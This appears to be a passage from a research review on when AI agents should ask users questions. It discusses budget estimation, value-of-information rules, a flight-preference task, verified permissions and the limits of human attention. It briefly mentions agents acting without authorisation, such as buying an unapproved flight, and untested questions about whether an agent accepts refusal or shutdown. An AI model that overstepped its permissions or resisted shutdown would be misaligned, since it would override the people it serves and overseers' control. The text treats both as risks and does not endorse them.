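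An agent also needs a realistic estimate of its remaining horizon. Without one, it would apply even the right rule for asking badly. *BAGEN* (2026) asked five leading models to estimate their remaining budgets as they worked. Their estimates were too optimistic, and they detected too late that they were going to fail.

A direct test would be to tell an assistant that it will make either one booking or fifty for the same traveller, keeping the first booking identical in both cases. The assistant could ask the traveller a question that is worth asking only if it will make fifty bookings.

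### Missing details and uncertain values

Most of these experiments concern missing facts about a task. In Gulati and colleagues' study, even a missing "goal" was text that the experimenters had removed and could restore exactly. By contrast, someone asked about her values may not have a ready answer, or may give one that she later regrets. The agent may also find no record of the answer, and may finish the task without learning that it guessed wrong.

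The closest test of value uncertainty is Dong and colleagues' flight task. The agent sees which flights a simulated traveller chose in five earlier rounds, then predicts which of three new ones she will prefer. Before predicting, it can ask her about the flights' eight features, such as price and number of stops. The value-of-information rule performed about as well as the best tuned alternative, or better, in nearly all settings across this and the other tasks. But the traveller's preferences were fixed and the agent made only one prediction, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would ask more if the answer also helped with later trips.

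Some of the evidence should carry over to questions about values. A question still takes someone's time and can delay other agents, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Early questions may matter even more, because a mistaken idea of what someone cares about can affect every later task. The measured figures are much less likely to carry over. For example, the rapid loss of value in the first few actions may be specific to short tool-use tasks.

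An agent that knows what someone wants may still lack permission to do it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, recommend keeping a record of verified permissions, separate from the agent's beliefs about the user's preferences. A traveller who has accepted ten suggested flights has shown something about her taste but hasn't authorised the agent to buy an eleventh. The experiments on asking also don't test whether an agent would accept a refusal or a shutdown, which depends on the incentives discussed in the previous section.

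Workplace reports show that people's attention is already a constraint. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people using OpenAI's Codex run several agents at once and step in when one needs clarification or correction. They also cite an internal study at Anthropic, where employees built tools to sort competing requests from their agents. When staff are short, managers at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the point at which customer-service agents pass a case to a person. Wang and colleagues don't report how often deployed agents stop to ask. That figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how much other work the agents had, what they could look up and how many later decisions the answers would inform.
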